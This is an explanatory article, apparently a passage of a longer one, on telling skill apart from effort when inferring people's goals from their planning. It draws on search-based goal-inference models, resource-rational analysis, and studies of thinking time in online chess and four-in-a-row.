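The budget η is how much the agent thinks on one occasion, and r and q describe how much it tends to think. All three count as effort if effort means the number of states examined. The parameters r and q have slightly different effects. An r of 4 and a q of about 0.905 also give an average budget of 38, but the standard deviation falls from about 28 to 20, so this agent works equally hard on average but more steadily.

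The heuristic h is part of competence. For mazes with doors and keys, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly used the number of rows and columns between the agent and the gem, which ignores both walls and doors. Alanqary and colleagues used the length of the route through the maze, which accounts for walls but not doors. An agent with this second heuristic takes sensible paths but overlooks the need for keys. In another task, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. A crude heuristic for this task counts the required conditions that are still unmet. A better one estimates the work left to do but doesn't account for how putting one block on another makes the lower one hard to reach.

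Zhang (2024), in the thesis *Planning and Goal Recognition in Humans and Machines*, suggests a similar division for the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people move coloured balls between pegs. Some participants had to work out a complete plan before their first move, and others could start whenever they liked. Zhang proposes modelling this difference as a change in how long the planner searches before it decides, and the effect of practice as a more accurate heuristic. Zhang leaves both ideas for future work.

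Search noise, γ, is harder to classify because it may reflect either skill or effort. Alanqary and colleagues introduce it because people may not rank states perfectly, which seems to be a matter of skill, but a planner may also rank states badly through lack of concentration. Someone who looked at each possibility more carefully might rank them more reliably while examining the same number. This extra effort would show up as a lower γ, with no change in η.

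Less noise doesn't always lead to better decisions either. Suppose γ and the budget are both 2 in the corridor. The agent that ignores the door now looks right instead of left 27% of the time, so it heads for the key by luck. The agent with the better heuristic looks left 27% of the time and ends up at the door. So γ measures how closely an agent follows its own heuristic, which is a skill only if the heuristic is good.

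Alanqary and colleagues added two more kinds of error to the model. With a small probability, the agent takes an action it did not plan, or temporarily confuses its goal with a similar one, as when someone means to spell "pear" and stacks the letters "paer". They suggest that an observer can often recognize a slip by how soon the person corrects it. Someone who turns back for the keys one step out of the house may have slipped, while someone who turns back at the bus stop probably forgot to plan for them. These errors are hard to classify as failures of skill or effort, because Alanqary and colleagues attribute unintended actions to carelessness or poor motor control, and only poor motor control is a lack of skill.

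### Running the search backwards

To infer this agent's goal exactly, an observer would have to sum over every possible plan and budget, which would take far too long. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate the answer with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search, which uses a limited set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it.

The algorithm begins by drawing goals from the prior and giving every hypothesis the same weight. After each new observation it does three things:

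1. It extends any plan that has run out, by drawing a budget and running the agent's own search.
2. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis were true.
3. It rescales the weights to add up to 1.

The probability of a goal is the total weight of the hypotheses that include it. The observer's view of the agent may be slightly inaccurate, so a hypothesis that makes a wrong prediction keeps a little weight. At the settings Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used, a hypothesis that puts the agent one square from its observed position has its weight cut by a factor of about 3,000 relative to one that matches that position. A wrong prediction about whether the agent has picked up a key cuts the weight by a factor of 19.

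Suppose a coat hangs on square −1 of the corridor. The observer assumes that the agent ignores doors, and has ten hypotheses in which the agent wants the coat and ten in which it wants the gem. Five of the gem hypotheses have a budget of 2 and five a budget of 5. The agent steps left to square −1. All the coat hypotheses predicted this, but only the gem hypotheses with a budget of 2 did, so the probability that the agent wants the gem falls from a half to a third. The agent then leaves the coat where it is and steps back to 0, which the coat hypotheses did not predict. In the surviving gem hypotheses, the plan had ended at the door, so the algorithm searches again from there, and both budgets lead back towards 0. The observer is now almost certain that the agent wants the gem.

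An observer who assumed the better heuristic would have inferred the wrong goal at the first step. All ten of its gem hypotheses would have predicted a move to the right, leaving the coat as the only goal with substantial probability.

A Boltzmann observer learns less from an agent turning back, because noisy actions make it fairly likely that the agent will undo its last step by accident. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a maze in which the Boltzmann observer kept favouring the wrong gem after the agent had turned back for a second key. They also describe an older approach from planning research, in which a plan's probability falls exponentially with the number of steps it takes beyond the shortest plan. Walking to the door and back before fetching the key adds two steps in the corridor, which lowers the plan's probability as much as two pointless steps anywhere else. If the agent locks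 itself out for good, no plan for the true goal remains, so there is no length to compare.

An observer with only a few hypotheses may miss the one that explains the agent's behavior. With r at 2 and q at 0.95, only about 0.7% of draws give a budget of exactly 2. Ten gem hypotheses would include one with that budget only about 7% of the time, so the observer would usually be unable to explain why an agent that wants the gem went to the door.

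When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the algorithm copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones. It can then try to revise the remaining hypotheses, either by proposing a goal close to the agent's current position or by planning again from around when a hypothesis stopped matching the observations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found these revisions necessary for plans that failed or went badly wrong. However, the revisions were slow and hard to tune, and the main accuracy tests did not use them.

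Assuming that people plan only a short way ahead also reduces the observer's computation, because it doesn't have to find a complete solution for every possible goal. Zhi-Xuan's *Research Statement* (2024) reports that the algorithm can process 10 to 75 actions a second on a single processor. Zhi-Xuan's doctoral thesis (2025) describes versions that handle hundreds of possible goals.

The agent has separate settings for skill and effort, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did not use the algorithm to estimate either one for a particular person. They chose r, q, γ and h in advance, and the observer inferred only the goal and the plan. The budgets behind the plans varied, but the observer averaged over them. An observer could in principle also infer the settings by including them in each hypothesis, but it would need many more hypotheses.

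### Inferring the budget

Jacob and colleagues do infer how much people think. In their latent inference budget model, each person or group has its own distribution of budgets, which the observer learns from behaviour. ("Latent" means that nobody observes the budget directly.) The agent draws a budget for each decision, so the probability of an action is an average over all the budgets it might have drawn:

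P(a | s, group i) = Σ Pᵢ(η) · π(a | s; R, η), summing over budgets η

Here Pᵢ(η) is the chance that a member of group i draws budget η, and π(a | s; R, η) is the probability that an agent with reward R and budget η takes action a. The method looks for the reward and the budget distributions that make the observed actions most likely.

Jacob and colleagues compute the sum without running a separate search for every possible budget. They use anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and still give a usable answer. In their definition, an anytime algorithm produces a series of intermediate results, each of which is enough to choose an action and takes a fixed amount of time to compute from the one before. A search with a budget of 20 therefore produces the results for every smaller budget too. It takes 20 steps, whereas separate searches would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210.

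The budget is defined differently for each task. In a maze with five exits, it is planning depth, the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The agent estimates a square's value by averaging the rewards at the exits, weighted by each exit's distance and reward. It looks a fixed number of steps ahead, finds the best square it could reach after each possible first move, and uses the values of those squares in a Boltzmann formula to pick a move. The five simulated agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead, and all estimated values the same way. The method recovered their budgets almost perfectly.

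In a game about describing colours, the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. A speaker with no budget uses the plain word for a colour. A speaker who reasons for one round may call a purple patch "blue", because the listener might otherwise pick another purple patch on display.

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows a promising line of moves, evaluates the position it leads to, and updates its estimates for the moves along the way. The budget is the number of positions the search adds. A neural network supplies the evaluations and suggests which moves to consider. The researchers trained one network on about 6 million moves from human games, then kept it fixed while fitting the budgets of different groups on about 75,000 moves.

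Because the model uses the same network for every group, strong and weak players start with the same initial judgements and differ only in how much they search. The inferred search budgets rose when players had more time, as a measure of effort should. They also rose with players' ratings. Strong players may search more, but the model would also represent better judgement as a larger budget, because the budget is the only thing that varies between groups.

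The corridor shows how this can mislead an observer. Suppose residents of the building know about the key and visitors do not, and everyone has a budget of 2. Residents walk right and visitors walk left. An observer who assumes that everybody ignores the door can explain the visitors with a budget of 2, but can explain the residents only with a budget of 3 or more. The observer concludes that residents think harder, when the real difference is that they know about the key. If the observer assumes that everybody counts the trip for the key, the observer cannot explain the visitors with any budget.

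Jacob and colleagues therefore separate effort from the goal and leave skill out of the comparison between people. This is reasonable when people have similar knowledge and differ mainly in how much time they have, but it makes less sense for a mix of beginners and experts.

### Speed and time

Even if everyone had the same heuristic, a larger budget would not necessarily mean more effort. If ρ is the number of states a person examines per second and T is the time they spend in seconds, then

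η = ρ · T

The search model makes the same predictions for a fast thinker and a patient one with the same budget, because only the product ρT affects where the search ends. The difference matters when the time available changes. Suppose two people in the corridor use the heuristic that ignores the door, and each has two seconds. The one who examines five states a second can examine up to 10 and goes for the key, while the other, at one state a second, examines 2 and walks up to the door.

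If effort is measured in time, a search budget reflects both effort and skill. Inferred budgets rise with chess ratings, but the budget alone doesn't show whether higher-rated players search faster, search longer or evaluate positions better.

In a search model, a difficult goal takes longer because it requires searching more states, and some researchers have used this to infer goals from pauses. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) gives the example of a security guard who watches someone stop for a long time outside a locked conference room. The pause suggests that the person wanted to get in, since somebody on the way to the lounge would have had nothing to think about.

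Zhang and colleagues compared their planner with people solving Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes to target squares. To convert search steps into seconds, they scaled the planner's steps so that its total planning time over all the puzzles matched the total for people. The scaled planner averaged 1.41 seconds for easy goals and 8.24 for hard ones, compared with 2.84 and 7.75 for people. Using a single scaling factor in effect gives everyone the same search speed. Zhang makes a related assumption in the thesis, where planning time depends only on the current state and the true goal, and so not on who is planning.

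This assumption could lead an observer to the wrong goal. Suppose an easy goal requires examining 8 states and a hard one requires 40, and the observer assumes that everyone examines 5 states a second. The observer would then infer the hard goal from an eight-second pause. But someone who examines one state a second would also pause for eight seconds over the easy goal.

Speed can also depend on the heuristic, because a more careful estimate may take longer. Suppose a planner in the corridor can judge each square in one second by ignoring the door, or in two and a half seconds by working out the trip for the key. Five seconds of thought gives a budget of 5 with the quick heuristic and 2 with the careful one. The careful planner has the better heuristic and the smaller budget, but both planners think for the same time and set off towards the key.

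## If people choose how hard to think, are skill and effort still separate?

In the search model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the agent draws its budget at random, so how long it thinks doesn't depend on how much it wants the goal. But people usually think harder about things that matter to them. Someone might study a map for ten minutes before a job interview and not at all before a stroll, and a person who grew up in the area might not need the map for either. If people adjust their effort like this, their effort is evidence about their goals, but it also depends on their skill.

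### When thinking is worth the cost

Russell and Wefald developed a theory of this kind for computers in 1991, called rational metareasoning. It treats each piece of thinking as an action that takes time but may improve the decision. The expected improvement from thinking more is called the value of computation.

Suppose someone leaving a building thinks the left exit is worth 10. The right exit is worth either 14, with probability 0.25, or 6, with probability 0.75, for an average of 8. Without further thought they would go left and get 10. If they first check a floor plan that shows what the right exit is worth, they will go right a quarter of the time and get 14, and otherwise go left and get 10, for an average of 11. Checking the plan therefore gains them 1 on average, and they should do it if that gain outweighs the effort. If the right exit could only be worth 9 or 7, checking would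 gain them nothing, because they would go left either way.

In real cases, the value of a thought is harder to calculate because it can depend on the thoughts that follow. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) gives the example of a chess player who is short of time and ignores a move that looks complicated. A first look at the move would be useful only if the player had time to work through the complications.

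Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned this way of thinking into a method for explaining human behaviour. They consider all the mental strategies that a person's brain could carry out, and predict that the person will use the one that maximizes

E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the thinking]

where E means the expected value. Much of the cost is opportunity cost, since time and attention spent on one decision are not available for the next. A researcher first describes the problem a person faces, then makes assumptions about which mental operations the person can perform and what each costs. The researcher works out the best strategy under those assumptions and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher can revise the assumptions and try again.

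Lieder and Griffiths think that people do not have to solve this equation in their heads, because evolution and learning have already found good strategies for most everyday decisions. They also relax the standard for people with limited experience, whose strategies only need to be the best on average across the situations those people have reason to expect.

Some choices that seem irrational are efficient by this standard. When people choose repeatedly between two options that pay off at random, they often choose each about as often as it pays, although always choosing the better one would earn more. Lieder and Griffiths describe a calculation by Vul and colleagues for an agent that decides by imagining possible outcomes. If acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining an outcome, the agent does best to imagine a single outcome and act on it, which produces the same pattern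 of choices. The best number of outcomes to imagine grows with the stakes, and experiments have found that people choose the better option more often as the payments get larger.

### The best amount of effort

A simple model shows how skill and effort become connected. Let s stand for a person's skill, e for the effort they spend, V for the value of the goal and c for the cost of each unit of effort. Suppose that

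P(success) = 1 − exp(−s·e)

so that each further unit of effort adds less to the chance of success. The person wants to maximize

V·(1 − exp(−s·e)) − c·e

and should stop when a little more effort would gain exactly what it costs, which happens when V·s·exp(−s·e) = c. The best effort is therefore

e* = ln(V·s/c) / s

or zero when V·s is no greater than c. With a V of 10 and a c of 1, the results are:

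| Skill (s) | Best effort (e*) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 3.47 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.30 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 95% |

The least skilled person does not try, because even the first moment of thought would not be worth the effort. At a skill of 0.2, trying is worthwhile but takes a lot of effort. Effort peaks at a skill of about 0.27 and then falls, because more skilled people soon reach a good chance of success and gain little from further thought.

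This pattern depends on the unit of effort. If e is time and s is search speed, then s·e corresponds to the search budget. The best budget is ln(V·s/c), which keeps rising with skill, from 0.69 at s = 0.2 to 2.30 at s = 1 and 3.00 at s = 2. A skilled person may therefore spend less time than a beginner and still search more, as the stronger chess players studied by Jacob and colleagues may have done.

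Effort also rises with the value of the goal, by an amount that depends on skill. Doubling V adds 0.35 units of effort at a skill of 2, 0.69 at a skill of 1 and 3.47 at a skill of 0.2. The beginner with a skill of 0.1 goes from no effort to 6.93 units.

An observer who wants to know how much the person values the goal can turn the formula round:

V = (c/s) · exp(s·e)

Suppose the observer knows that c is 1 and sees someone spend 2.30 units of effort. The goal is worth 10 to that person if their skill is 1, and 50 if their skill is 2. The value is higher in the second case because a person with a skill of 2 already has a 99% chance of success by then, and would only have kept going that long for something very valuable. An observer who mistook a skill of 2 for a skill of 1 would underestimate the value of the goal by a factor of five.

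So effort is evidence about how much someone wants a thing only if the observer knows both their skill and their cost per unit of effort. The cost matters because the best effort depends on V and c only through their ratio. A person with a skill of 1 would also spend 2.30 units on a goal worth 50 if each unit cost them 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a long pause as a sign that a person's goal was hard to reach. In this model, the pause could equally mean that the goal was important or that the person had time to spare.

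### Do people think longer when it helps more?

Online chess is a good way to test whether people adjust their effort, because the games record how long each move took and a chess program can estimate how much thinking would have helped. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed 12.49 million games from the website Lichess in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. They evaluated every position with Stockfish, a chess program that plays above grandmaster level when it searches 15 moves deep.

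For each position, they compared the move Stockfish would choose after searching only one move deep, a stand-in for a player's first impression, with the best move according to the deep search. They defined the benefit of computation as the difference between the two moves' chances of winning, as estimated by the deep search. In one of their examples, the shallow search chooses to capture a pawn with the queen, but moving the queen away lets the opponent force checkmate, so thinking further has a large benefit. When both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero.

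Players thought longer when the benefit was greater, in all 11 of the time limits that Russek and colleagues studied. As the benefit rose from 0 to 40 percentage points in the chance of winning, the average time for a move rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, or about 1% of the starting time in both cases. The relationship is reliable but leaves most of the variation in thinking time unexplained, since the rank correlation between thinking time and benefit within a single player's game was roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

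Players cannot know the benefit of thinking about a position until they have done the thinking, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit. They modelled the value of each of five candidate moves as a bell curve centred on the shallow evaluation, with a wider curve if the deep search had changed that evaluation by more. They averaged the benefit over the values that thinking might reveal. This measure predicted thinking times better than the first one did. Even when the deep search confirmed the first choice, players spent longer on positions with a high expected benefit. The measure still makes a generous assumption about what players know before they think, since the width of each curve comes from the deep search.

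Other measures of difficulty support the same conclusion. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports that strong players in fast games think longest when the gap in value between the leading moves is about a tenth of a pawn. This makes sense if players consider the value of computation, because either move will do when the gap is much smaller, and the better move is easier to see when it is much larger. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) reports that players in professional games spend longer on a move when they have more time left.

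### Knowing when to think

Stronger players' thinking times followed the benefit of computation more closely than weaker players' did at every time limit, though Russek and colleagues describe the difference as modest. The pattern remained when the researchers replaced Stockfish's shallow search with a program trained to imitate weaker players. This is evidence against the explanation that the shallow search resembles strong players' first impressions and so measures the benefit better for them.

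The simple model of effort predicts the opposite, at least for people who are skilled enough to try, because a larger V adds less to the more skilled person's effort. But the model assumes that people know how much they stand to gain. A weak chess player may not notice the threat that makes a position worth thinking about. Russek and colleagues conclude that expertise includes knowing when to spend time. This competence differs from making a good decision with a given amount of thinking, and it directly affects effort, so a beginner who rushes through a critical position may care about winning as much as an expert does.

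*Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) examines how players respond to having more or less time, using two positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times in Lichess games. In the first, thinking further had no benefit, and in the second, it raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players in slower games took longer over both positions, but the increase was much steeper in the second. Their moves in the second position also improved with more time, though the improvement soon levelled off.

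The researchers then compared players near the 20th percentile of skill with players near the 80th. The stronger players spent less time and made better moves in both positions. Where thinking helped, the weaker players increased their thinking time more as the games got slower, and the quality of their moves improved more. The stronger players already chose good moves in the fastest games.

This fits the simple model well. A slower game lowers c, the penalty on each second of thought, and halving c adds the same amount of effort as doubling V, so weaker players should increase their effort more. The finding doesn't contradict the result that stronger players are better at choosing when to think, because that result concerns how players divide their time between positions. However, two positions are little evidence for a general claim, and extra time does not always improve play. In four-in-a-row,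 a simpler game, it made people plan further ahead but not play better.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) asks whether an observer should expect a better or worse move when a player thinks for a long time. The player may have considered the move more carefully, or may not have known what to do. Both can be true in the simple model. Thinking longer improves any one person's chances, but the person with a skill of 0.2 spends more than twice as much effort as the person with a skill of 2 and fails ten times as often. An observer who compared different people might wrongly conclude that thinking causes mistakes.

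### Thinking about another thinker

Economists have made a similar argument about games in which players have to predict each other. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2016) models players who act as if they compare the cost and benefit of reasoning further. The cost depends on the player's cognitive ability, and the benefit depends on the game's payoffs. Depth of reasoning therefore depends on both skill and stakes, whereas standard models treat it as a fixed trait of the player.

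A player's choice also depends on how far they expect the other player to reason. Suppose two people each name a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many pounds, and anyone who names exactly one less than the other gets an extra £20. Naming 20 takes almost no thought. A player who expects the other to name 20 should name 19, and a player who expects 19 should name 18. Someone who has reasoned five steps ahead may still name 19 because they think their opponent is careless and will name 20. An observer who judged only by the number would conclude that this player had thought just one step ahead.

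To separate these influences, Alaoui and Penta ran an experiment that varied what players believed about the payoffs, about their opponents, and about their opponents' beliefs. The results supported their model. Raising the stakes for a player can change how deeply that player thinks, while telling the player that their opponent is stronger can change their choice even if they think no more deeply. An observer of people who bargain or compete would need to know about both effects.

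### Can the cost of thinking explain anything?

If researchers can choose the cost of thinking, c, their theory might be able to explain any behaviour. In the simple model, a person with a skill of 1 and a goal worth 10 does best to spend 1 unit of effort if c is 3.68, 4 units if c is 0.18, and none if c is 10 or more.

Bates, Sims and Jacobs, in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, object that resource-rational analysis does too little to restrict what counts as a limit on the mind. Researchers explain decision-making by limited time, and memory and attention by other limits. Bates and colleagues warn that this freedom could lead to "just-so" stories, and propose always using the same limit, the amount of information a person can store or transmit.

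Lieder and Griffiths reply that the mind has different kinds of limits. A shortage of time is not the same as a small working memory, and how much information a person can store is a poor guide to how much computation they can do with it. They accept that researchers need evidence for the limits they assume. Researchers should measure these limits independently where possible, for example by testing how fast people perform basic mental operations. Otherwise, they should judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour it was not designed to explain. Lieder and Griffiths also admit that these measurements are difficult, which makes resource-rational models hard to disprove in practice.

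Varying the stakes can test such a model even when the effort penalty c is unknown. If a person has a skill of 1 and is already trying, doubling the value of the goal should add 0.69 units of effort, whatever c is. A researcher could fit one observation of effort perfectly by adjusting c, but that would not change the predicted increase.

Russek and colleagues go further by measuring what chess players lose by using up time on the clock. They used the outcomes of games to estimate a player's chance of winning from the strength of the position and the time left. The loss from using, say, 20 seconds is how much this chance falls when the player has 20 seconds less. They did not use thinking times to estimate this loss, so they could not have adjusted the estimate to fit those times.

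The measured disadvantage of using time grows faster the more time a player uses, and it is larger when little time is left. A player who took this into account would think longer about positions where thinking helps more, though not proportionally longer, and would think longer in slower games. The players did both. Their behaviour fitted less well within a single game, where they moved slowest in the middle instead of speeding up steadily as the clock ran down. The time limit also affected their speed even when the time left was the same. Russek and colleagues suggest that players decide their opening moves in advance and learn a typical pace for each time limit.

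This answers the objection better than Lieder and Griffiths could in general terms, but it accounts only for the clock time that thinking uses. Two players with the same position and the same time left may differ in how tiring they find long calculation, and the one who moves quickly may be avoiding fatigue that no game record shows.

### How well do people choose their effort?

People could also be bad at deciding how hard to think. Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, tested this with 100 people who made a series of choices between seven gambles. Each gamble had four possible payoffs, one for each colour of ball that could be drawn from an urn, and participants knew how likely each colour was. The payoffs were hidden, and each one took a click and cost 1 cent to reveal. Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on every choice, so they could not save time by clicking less.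 The number of clicks was therefore a direct measure of effort.

The highest possible payoff was 25 cents in some rounds and $9.99 in others. In half the rounds of each kind, one colour was much more likely than the rest, so its payoffs mattered most. Lieder used a computer to search for the strategy with the best average payoff after subtracting the cost of clicking, and compared people with it.

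| Stakes | Likelihood of the colours | Clicks by people | Clicks by the best strategy found | People's net earnings as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Similar | 2.7 | 0.0 | 84.6% |
| Low | One much likelier | 3.1 | 3.6 | 87.5% |
| High | Similar | 11.0 | 14.0 | 90.0% |
| High | One much likelier | 8.6 | 7.4 | 92.9% |

People rightly put in more effort when the stakes were high. They often checked only the payoffs for the most likely colour and stopped at the first good one, a sensible shortcut that the computer had also produced. But when the colours were similarly likely, they clicked too much for small payoffs and too little for large ones. When one colour was much more likely, the errors were smaller and in the opposite direction. An observer therefore could not correct for these errors by assuming that everyone thinks, say, 20% too little.

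Lieder concludes that people's decisions in this task were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could be. The figure is an upper limit because there may be a better strategy than the one the computer found. But the true figure could also be higher than 88%. Lieder points out that the comparison ignores the mental effort of deciding what to look at next and may allow strategies that a human mind can't follow.

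Research on planning gives a similar figure. Lieder and Griffiths report 2018 work by Callaway and colleagues in which people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time taken, although their individual planning steps matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time. The model correctly predicted how people's planning would change between environments, and that they would settle for less as they gathered more information. Callaway and colleagues pursued this approach further in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022).

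In another commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Davis and Marcus argue that a serious version of the theory must assume that people balance effort against decision quality optimally, and they consider this assumption plainly false. Lieder and Griffiths answer that working out exactly how hard to think would take too much thinking. Even a person who makes the best use of limited resources will therefore overthink some decisions and rush others, and the theory requires only that their way of choosing effort works well on average. Lieder and Griffiths agree that people are not perfectly resource-rational, and describe assuming that they are as a tool for finding good hypotheses about how the mind works.

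That is a reasonable defence of a research method, but it doesn't much help an observer who infers a goal from effort. The observer is usually watching one person make one decision, and needs to know how close that person's effort is to the best amount. Scores such as 86% and 88% may overstate how close people are to it, because moderate errors in effort often lower the score only slightly.

In the simple model, a choice of effort that loses little net benefit can cause a large error in the inferred value of the goal. A person with a skill of 1, a goal worth 10 and a cost of 1 should spend 2.30 units of effort, but would still get about 88% of the best possible net benefit by spending 1.25 or 3.9 units. An observer who knew their skill and cost exactly, but assumed they had chosen the best effort, would infer that the goal was worth about 3.5 to them if they spent 1.25 units and about 49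 if they spent 3.9.

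## Do skill and effort come apart in people's own planning?

Estimating skill and effort separately makes sense only if they vary separately in people. Psychologists have mostly studied this with games. The player's goal is to win, so researchers can look for the cause of a mistake without guessing what the player wanted.

### Patterns or search?

The oldest dispute is about chess. In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot reported that masters grasp a position so quickly that they practically see a good move before they calculate anything. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed that masters have memorized many small arrangements of pieces, called chunks (between 10,000 and 100,000, by one estimate), and that recognizing a chunk brings a plausible move to mind. Dennis Holding objected that this theory left out looking ahead. He argued that strong players win because they search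 and evaluate well, guided by general knowledge of the game.

Holding's evidence included an experiment with randomly arranged pieces. Stronger players remembered these positions no better than weaker players, but they were better at finding the best move. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, replied that players recognize patterns in the positions they imagine as well as in the one on the board. A pattern suggests a move, the player imagines making it, and patterns in the new position suggest further moves. A memory test of the starting position therefore cannot settle the question. Gobet (1997), in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, had proposed that masters also store larger patterns with slots for details that vary, and can search among these patterns as well as among individual moves.

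In the search model's terms, Chase and Simon attributed chess masters' skill to a better heuristic, while Holding attributed it to a larger search budget. If Gobet and Simon are right, the two are hard to separate, because a player who recognizes more patterns will also search differently.

Evidence on how far chess players look ahead did not resolve the dispute. Gobet and Simon accepted that stronger players search slightly deeper on average, but not that they consider more alternatives. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) cites classical estimates that top players look 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another estimate of 13.8 for grandmasters. Chess is so complicated that researchers have struggled to build models that predict an individual player's moves, and have relied on indirect experiments or players' own accounts of their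 thinking.

### A game simple enough to model

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses an easier game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row in any direction wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, so nobody can think through them all.

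Their model of a player has a heuristic and a search, like the planner of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. The heuristic counts adjacent pairs that could still become four in a row, pairs with a gap, threes and completed fours, and measures how close the pieces are to the centre. Each of these features has a weight. If a player gives a three a weight of 5 and an adjacent pair a weight of 1, one three and two adjacent pairs are worth 7, minus whatever the opponent's pieces are worth.

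The search first scores every legal move with the heuristic and discards those that look much worse than the best. It then follows the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, scores the possible continuations at the end of that line, and uses those scores to correct the values of the earlier moves. After each round, the search has a fixed chance of stopping, in which case the player makes the move that looks best so far. This resembles the coin-tossing planner of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, except that here a single failure ends the search.

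The model also includes a kind of mistake that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left out. Before each move, the simulated player randomly overlooks some features on the board and leaves them out of every evaluation for that move, however long the search runs. The evaluations also vary randomly, and there is a small chance that the player makes a completely random move.

The researchers fitted ten parameters to each person's moves and converted them into three measures:

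- Planning depth is the length of the best line the model has found when it stops searching, averaged over 5,482 positions from real games.
- The feature drop rate is the probability of overlooking any given feature.
- Heuristic quality is the correlation between the heuristic's values and the true values of those positions, which the researchers calculated with a very long, error-free search.

Planning depth grows roughly with the logarithm of the search budget, because each additional step ahead multiplies the amount of search by about the same factor.

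In games between 40 people, the model correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves not used to fit it. Its search also matched players' thinking fairly well. The length of the search correlated with how long people took over a move (0.35 on average), and in an experiment with ten people, the squares it visited correlated with where they looked (0.54). People who knew the game could barely tell the model's moves from human ones, guessing correctly 55.4% of the time.

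### What practice changes

Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions over several days. Their playing strength rose by 90 ± 26 Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. On the usual scale, a player rated 90 points above an opponent is expected to score about 63% in games between them.

| Source of the gain | Elo points |
|---|---|
| Greater planning depth | 36 ± 11 |
| Fewer overlooked features | 46 ± 12 |
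| Change in heuristic quality | −6.6 ± 3.5 |

These add up to about 75 points, and the remainder is well within the margin of error. By the fifth session, players were looking about one step further ahead and overlooking features about 5 percentage points less often, but their heuristics had become slightly worse. Similarly, across players, playing strength correlated with planning depth (0.62) and with the feature drop rate (−0.73), but hardly with heuristic quality (0.11).

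The players also moved slightly faster in later sessions, so they were planning deeper while spending less time thinking. The search budget is speed multiplied by time, so they must have been searching faster. (Discarding more moves early could also increase depth, but this had only a small effect on the measure.) Depth in this experiment therefore behaves more like skill than effort, and an observer who overlooked the gain in speed might conclude that winning had become more important to the players.

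Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that practice helps people recognize important features faster, leaving time to evaluate more positions. They showed 96 positions for ten seconds each to 19 people who had completed the five sessions and 19 who had never played, and asked them to rebuild each position from memory. In one position, 16 of the experienced players correctly rebuilt a line of three, compared with 8 of the newcomers. Experienced players generally took longer, which could explain some of their accuracy, but they were more accurate on lines of three even in the same amount of time. This supports Gobet and Simon's view that pattern recognition and deep search are linked. A single improvement in perception could therefore raise both measures that rose with practice.

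Perhaps heuristic quality stayed the same in the laboratory because the players had little left to learn about which positions are good. Most people can guess that three in a row is worth more than two. The researchers also had data from more than 1.2 million people who had played the game on a mobile app. They randomly chose 1,000 who had played at least 100 games and compared five successive blocks of 20 games. Depth rose and oversights fell, as in the laboratory, and slower play did not explain the greater depth. But heuristic quality also rose by about 0.05, from 0.479 to near the laboratory players' starting value of 0.530.

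Practice can improve judgement when there is room for improvement. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of features to matter more in chess or Go, where useful patterns are much less obvious.

### More time and more oversights

Practice changes many things at once, so the researchers used time limits to change the amount of thinking more directly. Another 30 people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move, chosen at random for each game. Planning depth rose by about 0.6 steps from the shortest limit to the longest. A measure of effort should rise in this way, so the result is good evidence that the model picks up real differences in how far people search.

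However, the players did not play better with more time. They overlooked features about 4 percentage points more often at the longest time limit, and the researchers suggest this cancelled out the benefit of the deeper search. Heuristic quality did not clearly change.

It is not clear why people overlook more when they have more time. Perhaps they relax when the clock is less urgent, or concentrate on one promising line and neglect the rest of the board. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, if attention counts as effort, players with more time put in more effort by one measure and less by another.

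Attention is hard to classify as purely a skill either. It improved with practice, as a skill would, but it also varied with the game's time limit within a single session, and a person's skill should not change that quickly. Small changes in attention can also have a large effect. If a good move depends on noticing three separate lines of pieces, a player with a feature drop rate of 25% notices all three 42% of the time, and a player with a rate of 20% does so 51% of the time.

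Some mistakes are hard to explain without oversights. People sometimes fail to complete their own four in a row, or to block an opponent who is about to win. Looking one move ahead is enough to find a win, so a shallow search can't account for missing it, and the player surely knows what a win is worth. Boltzmann noise cannot easily account for it either, because it makes such a serious mistake very unlikely unless β is so low that the player's other moves are close to random. The researchers used recordings of players' eye movements to examine moves that the model could explain only by an oversight. In most of their examples, the player had never looked at the square they should have chosen.

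An oversight also calls for a different kind of help. Someone who searches too little may need more time, and someone with a poor heuristic may need teaching. A player who has missed a threat may only need someone to point it out.

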